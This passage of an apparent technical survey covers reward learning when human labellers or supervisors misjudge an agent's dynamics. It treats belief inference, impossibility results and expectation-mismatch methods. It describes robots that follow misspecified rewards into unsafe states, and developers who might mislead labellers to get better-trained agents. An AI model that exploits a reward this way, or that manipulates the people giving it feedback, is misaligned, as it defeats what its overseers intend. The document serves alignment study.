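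One remedy is to show labellers how the agent really behaves before they compare clips. But labellers need to predict how the car will drive after training, and the developer can only show them the current car or an earlier model. Early in training the car may drive terribly, and a labeller who judges the finished car by that footage will underrate it, which was the harmful mistake on the grid. If training alternates between labelling and learning, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, the developer can update the footage before each round of labelling.

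Typical footage also rarely shows the situations that matter most. If one clip in 200 shows the car near a cliff, a labeller who watches 30 clips has about a 14% chance of seeing one. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) proposes showing people how a robot acts in critical states instead, so that they learn more quickly which situations it can handle. The paper tests this by asking people how much they trust the robot and by letting them take over the controls. People who judge the robot's skill accurately should take over only in critical states that it probably can't handle.

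A labeller who sees only critical moments may think that the car is usually near a cliff. Even 30 clips of the cliff road would be too few to judge whether the car falls on more than the acceptable 1.5% of trips. If it falls on 3%, twice the acceptable rate, 40% of labellers who watched 30 trips would see no fall. Telling them the measured rate would work better, provided they understood the figure and used it. People also form beliefs about a robot from its appearance, so they will have opinions about the car's skill before they watch any footage.

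### Calibration and manipulation

If the car usually drives well, footage of good driving helps labellers predict what it will do, but if it usually crashes, the footage misleads them. A developer who wants bold driving has a motive to show the footage even when it is misleading.

The paper defines the ideal belief only by how well the trained agent performs, so the ideal belief can be false. On the grid with 10% noise, the false belief that the agent was perfect led to twice the return of the true one. A developer who took the definition literally would have lied to the labellers to get a better agent. The developer can get the same labels honestly by telling labellers how often the car errs and then asking, "Which clip would you prefer if the car drove perfectly from here on?"

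How much a developer may influence labellers also depends on why it is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the designers' own judgement, provide independent evidence about some fact, or represent the public, with their own authority over what the system does. A developer can reasonably train people in the first role to apply company policy. In the second, coaching can spoil the evidence the developer wants. In the third, the developer should give labellers accurate information about the car, but steering them towards an answer takes away the decision they were supposed to make.

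Coyne recommends splitting the task into parts and deciding on the right role for each. For the car, the chance of a fall is a factual question, and the developer has better data on it than any labeller. How much danger is worth a shorter trip is a question for the people who will share the road. A labeller comparing two driving clips answers both questions at once, so trying to correct the answer to the first can easily affect the answer to the second.

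Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their training and rewording are meant to change how people express a reward, not the reward itself. This distinction is clear in the delivery game, where the researchers assigned the rewards, but nobody assigned rewards to the people watching the driving clips. Dandekar and colleagues also cite work by Lichtenstein and Slovic on how people can form a preference while being asked about it. If that happens here, some labellers may have no settled view on speed and safety when they watch a video, and the video could influence the view they form.

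A developer could check by asking labellers for forecasts as well as preferences, for example by asking how likely the car is to hit something in the next minute. If the crash video changes labellers' forecasts, and they then make the same choices as others with those forecasts, it has probably changed only what they expect. If labellers who saw the video give the same forecasts as everyone else but still prefer slower driving, it has changed how much risk they will accept.

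## Misjudged robots and misread controls: inferring beliefs along with rewards

Asking labellers for forecasts works only if the developer thinks of the right questions. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to work out people's beliefs from their ratings instead. Their learner uses the same ratings to estimate both the reward function and what the rater believes the robot's actions do.

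They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that slips and can get stuck on the living room's hardwood floor, so it cleans only the other rooms. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it low marks. Another owner, who thinks the robot cleans only one room at a time, gives high marks to a robot that is stuck in the living room and slowly cleaning it. A learner that assumes both owners are well informed would misinterpret both owners' marks.

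Marklund and Van Roy's learner has no guarantee when the labeller is wrong about the actions inside a clip. Gong and Zhang try to handle that case by modelling the false belief directly.

### How a rating can reveal a belief

In their model, the rater first works out how the robot ought to behave, given what the rater wants and what the rater thinks each action does. This gives an expected policy π̃, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. The rater then marks the robot by how closely it follows that policy:

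rating = top mark × [π̃(a₁|s₁) × π̃(a₂|s₂) × … × π̃(aₙ|sₙ)]^(1/n)

Suppose the top mark is 5 and the robot takes three actions. If the rater gives each a probability of 0.9, the rating is 4.5. If the rater gives the third only 0.1 instead, the rating falls to about 2.2.

The learner starts with a prior distribution over rewards and another over the rater's beliefs about where each action leads. It then repeats four steps:

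1. Draw samples of a reward and a belief.
2. For each sample, compute the policy that such a rater would expect.
3. Predict the ratings from that policy.
4. Shift both distributions towards the samples whose predictions match the real ratings.

This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian calculation that would be too hard to do exactly.

Gong and Zhang first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One simulated rater confused up with down, and another confused all four directions. The table shows how far each learner's estimates were from the truth, so lower is better.

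| Learner | Reward error (up and down swapped) | Belief error (up and down swapped) | Reward error (all four mixed) | Belief error (all four mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| A variant of SERD, an earlier joint method | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Maximum-entropy method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

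The full method recovered the belief almost exactly and the right pattern of rewards, though not their exact sizes. When up and down were swapped, the two learners that assumed correct beliefs inferred roughly the opposite of the true reward. A rater who wants the robot at the top and thinks the Down action moves it up will rate Down highly. A learner that assumes the rater understands the action then infers that the rater wants the robot at the bottom.

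The same example shows why it is hard to infer beliefs and rewards together. A rater who wants the top but has the directions swapped favours the same action in almost every cell as a rater who wants the bottom and has the directions right. The two differ mainly in where their preferences are strongest, which is near each rater's goal, because the reward changes fastest there. A learner can detect this difference in simulated ratings that follow its own formula, but real people's ratings may be too imprecise to show it.

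### Two robots that fetch coffee

Gong and Zhang then tried the method on people. A robot had to buy a cup of coffee and carry it to an office. In the rain it could use an umbrella, but it might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a non-humanoid mobile robot. The researchers recruited 20 people per group on Mechanical Turk and kept 12 in each after removing those who failed a check or finished in under three minutes.

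Before the participants saw either robot do anything, they answered two questions on a five-point scale.

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

The researchers had set up the task so that the humanoid was less likely to spill, the opposite of what people believed. Each participant then rated seven examples of the robot's behaviour. From these ratings, the full method inferred that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry, which matched their answers. The version of the method that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared less about keeping the humanoid dry.

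This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study tested whether the method put two group averages in the right order on each of two questions, and random guessing would get both right one time in four. The robot's appearance changed what people wanted as well as what they believed, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a false belief. People's answers to the two direct questions had also revealed the misjudgement before anyone rated anything.

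### The same goal on safe or slippery ground

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a larger study that changed people's beliefs while keeping the goal fixed. The 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped an elf plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. A random half saw a grassy landscape and the rest saw ice. In each half, the researchers randomly told some people that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't learn whether what they had been told was true.

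The researchers had computed the best route under each belief. Each step deducted 1 point, a fall deducted 100 and reaching the cookie added 10. On slippery ground, a step beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it, which made the step about 33 points worse on average. A long detour was therefore well worth taking if the ground was slippery, but only wasted steps if it was stable.

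Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a proposed route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to replan, as a stand-in for switching a robot off. The researchers scored each person's feedback by how close it came to the routes that suit slippery ground. They also asked each person how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge.

A mediation analysis split the effect of the instructions into two parts. The first is the effect through rated risk, where the instructions change the rating and people with higher ratings give more cautious feedback. The second is the effect that remains among people with the same rating. The table gives the difference between the slippery and stable instructions in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

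| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on rated risk | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Effect on feedback through rated risk | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| Remaining effect on feedback | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The two parts add up to a large effect, about one standard deviation in each landscape. The rated risk mediated a little over half of this effect on grass and about a third on ice. The researchers found no significant differences between the three kinds of feedback, so a developer probably can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

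Several things could explain the remaining effect. A single rating is a crude measure of what someone believes, so it probably misses part of the belief's effect. People may also have treated the instructions as orders. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground rather than telling people what to do, but one instruction opened with "BE CAREFUL!" and the other with "Relax". The effect attributed to rated risk is also somewhat uncertain, because naturally cautious people might both expect more slips and choose safer routes. The researchers adjusted for earlier measures of belief and behaviour, which should remove some of this bias.

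The study is better evidence than the driving videos that beliefs about the environment change feedback, because it measured those beliefs directly and kept every participant's data, however confident they felt. But nobody trained a reward model on the feedback, so the study doesn't test whether a learner would mistake the caution for a preference for long routes.

### What people think the controls do

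The same confusion arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's own actions instead of their judgments of a robot's actions. It usually assumes that the person acts nearly as well as they can. In an early essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. Someone who takes a useless drug may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects.

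Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with this by first learning the person's beliefs from tasks where the goal is already known. If someone presses the left key when trying to reach the right side of a screen, and the right key when trying to reach the left side, they probably believe the keys are swapped. An observer who didn't know the goal couldn't tell this person from one who understands the keys and wants to reach the opposite side.

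Their model of the person uses a noisy form of the usual value calculation:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The sums run over all actions available in the state. The second line averages over the next states s′ predicted by the person's believed dynamics T. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the true dynamics and solves for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues supply R for a set of practice tasks and solve for T, choosing the beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable. They can then use those beliefs to infer the reward in a new task.

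This requires knowing the rewards of the practice tasks and the real dynamics, and the person's belief must stay the same while they act. But one practice task isn't enough, because a person's actions on a single task fit the belief that every key leads straight to the target. More tasks with different targets rule this out. The researchers also tried restricting beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, so the person could confuse the keys but couldn't imagine moving through a wall. This helped when the simulated person had mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place.

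In a 7-by-7 grid, the method accurately inferred the person's beliefs about the controls, and a standard learner using those beliefs recovered accurate rewards from the person's misguided actions. The same learner failed when it was set up as if the person knew the controls. Reddy and colleagues also tried estimating rewards and beliefs together with a variant of SERD, which did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. In another simulation, the first method correctly inferred that a user was steering as if inertia didn't exist.

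Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The method found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. For each key press, an assistance program used this finding to work out where the player would expect the craft to go, then chose the action that came closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

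The program that helped each player used a model learned from earlier players, and a model fitted afterwards to the player's own actions was the same. These players therefore seem to have shared an error, which comparing labellers with one another would not reveal. The error may not have been a false belief, because someone who knows the speed of the game but can't react in time would act similarly and would also benefit from slower movement. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. Allowing for the error helps a reward learner either way, since the players didn't want to crash, but the difference matters if the developer hopes to fix the problem by explaining the physics. The study with human players tested only assistance, so the evidence that this method recovers rewards comes from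 simulated users.

### How far a wrong belief can move the reward

The bound that Hong and colleagues proved for demonstrations has an exact form. Suppose a number or list of numbers θ describes the reward. Let θ\* be the truth and θ̃ the learner's estimate. Let D be the average gap between the person's real action probabilities and those the learner's model would predict if it knew θ\*. (The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two agree.) The average is over the states the person visits. Then the expected squared error satisfies

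‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ 2D / c

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ̃ that best fits the person's actions. Since the fit has curvature of at least c, θ\* must fit worse than θ̃ by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². D is how much worse θ\* fits than a perfect model of the person would, and θ̃ can't fit better than a perfect model, so (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² is at most D. Because the distance is squared, halving the bound on the distance between the two rewards requires reducing D to a quarter.

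Their second bound, for false beliefs about the dynamics, is

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. Δ is the largest total difference between the probabilities the person believes in and those the learner assumes, for any one action in any one state.

These bounds can be far too loose to use as a forecast, and the simulation results are a better guide. In one of the paper's grid experiments, an agent with five actions moves in an unintended direction 30% of the time, the goal is worth 3 and γ is 0.98. If the person thinks this happens 25% of the time, Δ is 0.1 and the bound on D is 7,500, so the squared reward error is at most 15,000 / c. The learner considered only goal values from 1 to 4, which already limits the squared error to 9, so the bound is useful here only if c is above about 1,700.

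The experiment also illustrates how such an error arises. A person who underestimates the risk heads past pools of lava towards the distant goal, even though a safe stopping point worth 1 is nearby. A learner that assumes the person knows the risk will tend to overestimate what the goal is worth to them.

Without a lower limit on c, no such bound holds. For any task with continuous actions, any recorded dataset and any tolerance, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who stays within that tolerance of the learner's model in every state. The reward inferred from that person's data still has more than half the largest possible squared error. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ favours higher numbers. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that when θ is almost 0 they greatly overrate a tiny interval around 1. If the learner observes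 only a pick of 1, it infers that θ is near 1 when θ is really near 0.

The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks, without such a contrived person. The paper gives a 3-by-3 grid where going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up is therefore evidence for both ranges.

Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. They then changed the learner's model of the player in stages, from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred where the person was trying to land. This supports the idea that better models of people give better rewards. But the researchers knew which way to move the model because they already had a copy of the behaviour it was meant to match, including how that behaviour depended on the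 goal. A developer who doesn't know the goal can't measure D, so can't tell how far off the model is.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Predicting someone's actions well doesn't solve this problem. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does 99 days of boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts their actions correctly on 99% of the days. A learner that infers the right goal but makes small mistakes about the plan could easily be less accurate.

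More data would eventually expose that particular mistake, for instance when a shortcut to the goal appears. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more data isn't enough in general. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's reasoning, with its biases and false beliefs. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). The paper assumes the observer already knows this policy perfectly, so further observation adds nothing.

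Take the labeller who thinks that a left turn at the edge of the grid leads to the treasure. If this person steered the robot, they would push left against the wall. Each of these explanations fits:

- They want the treasure and think that left leads to it.
- They want to push left, and do what they want.
- They want nothing, and push left out of habit.
- They hate pushing left, and always do what they hate most.

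The general proof is that, for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward, so every reward remains possible. Whatever the AI system does, there is a possible reward for which its loss, compared with the best policy, is at least half the largest possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The last three explanations on the list come close to that minimum, since each needs only the policy and a few more instructions. A realistic account also has to describe the person's goals and biases, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue makes it longer.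 Simplicity also can't determine whether the person wants something or hates it, because changing the sign of the reward and having the planner change it back gives the same behaviour and adds almost no length.

This part of the argument is less certain than the proof, because program length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the realistic account is very short. The paper therefore limits its claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

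The ambiguity would be harmless if the aim were only to predict the person. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, compares it to having two theories of physics that always make the same predictions, so the choice between them makes no practical difference. But a robot that acts on the inferred reward has to choose between the explanations. Under the first it should go right, to the real treasure, and under the second it should help the person push against the wall.

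Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about how goals relate to behaviour, and that it can't get these from observation. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment existed. Most people would not conclude that an AI assistant should offer Bob cigarettes, because they know things about addiction that Bob's behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

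Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result applies only when the person's way of reasoning is unknown. Their own method fixes the way of reasoning and infers only the reward and the belief. This rules out a person who always does what they hate most, but if beliefs are unrestricted, many rewards still fit. For any reward that ranks one state best and another worst, the person could believe that whatever they usually do leads to the best state and anything else leads to the worst. Any behaviour would then be perfectly rational. Gong and Zhang accept that several answers can fit the same ratings, and that learning the dynamics as well makes this worse. Their method relies on its prior distributions to choose among the answers.

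Reddy and colleagues rely on practice tasks with known rewards, while Marklund and Van Roy assume that labellers compare bootstrapped returns. Practice tasks have the advantage that a developer can arrange them, by giving someone an agreed goal and watching what they do. It is harder to find errors this way without assuming what kind to look for. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and others, who tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

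The developer can also ask people what they believe. Answering is a behaviour too, so trusting the answers requires another assumption, that people report their beliefs accurately. This seems safe for a belief as simple as whether a robot can climb stairs.

### People who are still learning

All these methods treat the person's belief as fixed, but people learn as they act. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer from someone whose early choices are mistakes. One of their examples is a service that recommends films to a viewer who is still finding out which films they like. The service sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much the viewer enjoys them.

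The answer depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose first that the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the viewer by recommending whatever the viewer chose last time. If enjoyment is measured from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 point more than the limit on the viewer's total loss. But the observer can't learn how much the viewer likes the options they don't choose. A viewer who has watched only thrillers from the start may like nothing else or may like every genre equally, and has made no mistakes in either case.

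An observer can learn more from a viewer whose choices are noisier. If the viewer chooses by a logistic formula with a known amount of randomness, and their estimates of what they enjoy approach the truth, the observer can recover the whole reward, up to a constant, by counting choices. Say the viewer truly likes thrillers 1 point more than comedies, but doesn't know this for the first 100 evenings and chooses evenly between them. Once they know, they choose thrillers about 73% of the time. As these later choices outnumber the early ones, the observer's estimate of the gap rises to about 0.89 after 1,000 evenings and about 0.99 after 10,000.

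Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks in this way, though the guarantee is weak if the viewer almost never tries some genre. They also prove a version for tasks with many states, where the person learns the value of each action. In these tasks, the person might also correct an error about the dynamics with experience.

The guarantee requires the person's total error to grow more slowly than the number of choices. A belief that stays wrong by the same amount breaks this condition because it adds the same error with every choice. The result therefore covers someone who tries the left edge of the grid, hits the wall and changes their mind, but not a labeller who never sees the robot reach the wall.

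## Two switches with swapped effects: a hand-written reward

A learner has to infer what a person wants from labels, ratings or demonstrations. A person can instead write the reward function by hand, but may then write a false belief directly into it. In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing more after reaching either. A supervisor who wants the robot to end up safe confuses the switches and writes a reward that sends it to the unsafe state.

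Suppose the left switch is the safe one, but the supervisor thinks the right one is. The supervisor gives the robot 1 point for pressing right and nothing for pressing left. The robot knows what the switches do, but it presses right because that earns the point.

The supervisor cares about the end state but has rewarded what they think leads to it. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people often write solution strategies into rewards along with their goals. This is the hand-written version of treating means as ends in a learned reward.

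### The supervisor's version and the robot's version

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe the task twice, once as the supervisor imagines it and once as the robot faces it. Each version is a Markov decision process without a reward. Both have the same states and starting state, but the actions and their effects may differ. The framework treats the robot's version as correct.

An *expectation set* lists what the supervisor wants. Each expectation names some states and limits how often the robot may visit them. The measure is the occupancy frequency x(s), the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. The switch supervisor has two expectations:

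- x(safe) > 0
- x(unsafe) = 0

A reward is *human-sufficient* if, in the supervisor's version, every policy that the supervisor thinks the robot might choose under it would meet every expectation. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's version breaks an expectation there. The reward that gives a point for pressing right is both human-sufficient and misspecified.

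Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about a true reward, because the supervisor's reward produces the right behaviour in the supervisor's version of the environment. The supervisor's expectations apply in both versions, so Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot should try to meet those instead, or recognise that it can't.

### Can one reward fit both versions?

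The main theorem states that for some pairs of versions and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The proof uses the switches. The supervisor will accept a reward only if pressing right earns at least as much as pressing left, but the robot is certain to end up safe only if pressing left earns more, so no reward meets both conditions.

The proof depends on the paper's definition of a reward, which belongs to a state and an action taken there. The end states allow no actions, so only the presses can be rewarded. The last row of the table shows the result if the robot can "stay" in an end state and earns 1 point for each step it stays in the safe one.

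| Reward | What the supervisor expects | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing right | Presses right, ends safe | Presses right, ends unsafe |
| 1 for pressing left | Presses left, ends unsafe | Presses left, ends safe |
| The same for both switches | Presses either | Presses either |
| 1 per step in the safe state | Presses right, ends safe | Presses left, ends safe |

The supervisor is still wrong about the switches, but the reward for the safe state works in both versions.

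The paper's definitions seem to require this change. A state's occupancy frequency is a sum over the actions taken there, so it is always 0 for an end state without actions, and no policy could meet the first expectation. Adding a "stay" action fixes this, but it also allows a reward to be assigned to the safe state, and the example no longer proves the theorem. Counting arrivals instead would make the example work, as long as the reward couldn't depend on where the robot arrives.

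An earlier draft, *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (2024), attached rewards to states and sketched a different proof. In effect, the supervisor wants the robot to visit at least one of two places. The robot might slip into a forbidden state on the way to one of them, and which one depends on the version of the environment. Rewarding both places and penalising the forbidden state heavily enough would work in both versions, provided that each offers a safe route to one of the places. The sketch, however, suggests that each version would need a reward for a different place.

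The theorem still holds for rewards on states, as another example shows. Suppose a robot has to inspect a warehouse and a workshop, and in each room it can stay or move on. The supervisor thinks that the robot enters the warehouse first and that a one-way door leads from there to the workshop. In fact the robot enters the workshop first, and the door leads the other way. The robot is sure to move on only if the second room gives more reward per step than the first, because with equal rewards it may stay in the first room forever. The workshop therefore has to give more reward in the supervisor's version and the warehouse has to give more in the real one, so no reward that depends only on the room fits both.

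This example fails too if the state also records which rooms the robot has visited, because the supervisor can then reward having inspected both. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention the same change to the state for cases where the supervisor cares about the order of visits. So the theorem is correct, but its result comes as much from limits on what the reward can depend on as from the supervisor's mistake.

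*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a person who cares about actions but can reward only states, the reverse of the switch supervisor, who cares about an outcome but can reward only actions. The task is to take action 1 in the first of two states and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so an agent doing the task ends up staying in the first state, which must therefore earn more. In the other environment the effects are swapped, and the second state must earn more. No single reward for states works in both environments, but a reward for the actions themselves would.

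### Limits of rewarding the outcome

Rewarding the safe state lets the robot choose the switch, which helps because the robot knows better than the supervisor what each switch does. If the supervisor were right about the switches and the robot wrong, rewarding the switch press would be safer. A robot that has to learn by trial and error what the switches do might also have to enter the unsafe state in the process.

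The supervisor also has to choose the size of each reward, and the right size can depend on the dynamics. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) points out that reward values often need changing when the environment changes, even for a goal as simple as reaching one state and avoiding others. On the cliff road, a penalty of 200 keeps the car inland if the chance of a fall is above about 1.5%, but at 0.1% the penalty has to be about 5,800. A designer who wants no falls but misjudges the risk could reward the right outcomes and still set the penalty too low to keep the car inland.

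*Tiered Reward* (2022) offers a partial remedy by arranging rewards in tiers that do not depend on the environment. With suitable gaps between the tiers, the resulting policies are provably Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better in one respect without doing worse in another. Pareto-optimality allows trade-offs, so it does not guarantee that the agent will never enter the unsafe state.

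### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the reward she wrote is no evidence of whether she minds lava. A robot that takes this into account can go round the lava.

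The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer intends:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in the intended environment)

Here the robot is assumed to pursue the written reward, and β sets how good the designer is at choosing one. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward. In simulations where lava covered 5% of the map, a robot that planned cautiously with these probabilities entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The same caution would also keep it away from something unexpected but valuable, such as a pot of gold.

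Mechergui and Sreedharan object that inverse reward design looks for a single reward that suits both the intended and the actual environment, and their theorem shows that such a reward may not exist. The objection holds for the warehouse and the workshop if rewards can depend only on the room, but it holds for the switches only if rewards can depend on nothing except the presses.

Suppose the candidate true rewards can depend on switch presses or end states, and the robot uses the supervisor's false version as the intended environment. In that version, pressing right and ending safe always go together, so the written reward could mean either that the supervisor wants the right switch pressed or that the supervisor wants the robot to end up safe. In the real task, these two goals require different switches, so the robot has a reason to ask. If the candidates cover only end states, the robot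 infers that the supervisor prefers the safe one and presses left. The developer can choose the candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only one thing about the space of true rewards, that a Bayesian calculation over it is feasible.

This works only if the robot knows what the supervisor believes. Otherwise it would infer that the supervisor wants the unsafe state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of designers' errors and left systematic errors to future work.

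### Inferring expectations and asking about them

Mechergui and Sreedharan's own method also requires the supervisor's version of the task. It assumes that an earlier step has inferred the supervisor's beliefs, that the supervisor expects the robot to behave optimally, and that each expectation concerns either a goal state the robot must visit or a forbidden state it must avoid.

The calculations use linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The basic one finds the best policy by choosing x(s, a), the discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s:

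maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s) for every state s

Here start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, and T(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The constraint makes the number of visits to each state match the number of arrivals. The method then works as follows:

1. Solve the program in the supervisor's version with the written reward. This gives the highest return that the supervisor thinks is possible.
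2. For each state, look for a policy with that return that visits the state. If there is none, the state may be forbidden.
3. For each state, look for a policy with that return that avoids the state. If there is none, the state may be a goal.
4. In the robot's version, look for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possible forbidden state. The program may break these requirements, but each breach has a cost, and it minimises the total.
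5. If the total is 0, use the policy. Otherwise, ask the supervisor about the states involved: "do I need to avoid s?" or "do I need to visit s?" Turn confirmed requirements into strict ones, drop the others and return to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 work because the written reward is human-sufficient. If an optimal policy in the supervisor's version visited a forbidden state or missed a goal, the supervisor would have rejected the reward. The candidates therefore include all the real goals and forbidden states, along with some that don't matter.

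The switch example works without asking the supervisor any questions. Let γ be 0.9 and let the robot stay in whichever end state it reaches. In the supervisor's version, the best policy presses right and visits the start and the safe state, so those are the possible goals and the unsafe state is possibly forbidden. In the robot's version, pressing left gives x(start) = 1, x(safe) = 9 and x(unsafe) = 0, which meets every requirement, so the robot presses left even though it gets no written reward for doing so.

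The formula printed for step 4 appears to contain a mistake. It requires the visits to each possible goal, plus the size of any breach, to be at least 0, which every policy satisfies. If the robot could wait at the start forever, waiting would pass the test. The right-hand side needs to be a small positive number.

An extension covers supervisors who predict the robot's choices only roughly. A state is then a candidate if at least one sufficiently likely policy visits or avoids it, so there will probably be more questions.

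### Results on grid tasks

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid task, each in four sizes with five random layouts per size. In each task, the simulated supervisor had a slightly wrong version of the grid. In one kind, the supervisor didn't know about a moving walkway that the robot could use. The table shows averages for the largest grids.

| Task | Grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by the baseline |
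|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The method used queries about an average of at most 12% of the states in these grids. Minimax-regret querying, another query-based method, solved none of the tasks within 30 minutes. The baseline in the last column, a modified form of inverse reward design, took less than a second but broke about one to six expectations per task.

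However, the baseline is much simpler than the original inverse reward design. It gives a high reward to every possible goal and a negative one to every possible forbidden state, then finds the best policy for that single reward. Unlike the original, it doesn't account for uncertainty or act cautiously. It also can't ask follow-up questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had suggested as the next step. The comparison is therefore better evidence that asking questions helps than that inverse reward design is weak. The experiments also put rewards on states, so they don't test the arrangement that makes the switch example fail.

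Mechergui and Sreedharan's method breaks no expectations because it is designed either to find a policy that meets them all or to report that it has no solution. The published results don't include how often it found no solution. The guarantee depends on correct answers, which in these experiments came from the true list of goals and forbidden states.

A real supervisor's answers could reintroduce the false belief. Suppose the supervisor thinks a doorway is the only way to the goal. Every optimal policy in their model of the environment passes through it, so the doorway becomes a possible goal, and the robot may ask whether it needs to go there. The supervisor could reasonably say yes, meaning only that the robot can't reach the goal otherwise. The method would then make the doorway a strict requirement, even if the robot's own model includes a better route.

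A follow-up, *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025), makes such questions more likely. It looks for subgoals that the user hasn't stated, and its candidates are the bottleneck states, which a robot has to pass through to finish the task. Some of these, such as a security check, will matter to the user for their own sake, and others only as a way to reach the goal. The robot could tell them apart by asking, "If I could reach the goal another way, would you still want me to go through here?"

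## An assistant whose work is only partly visible

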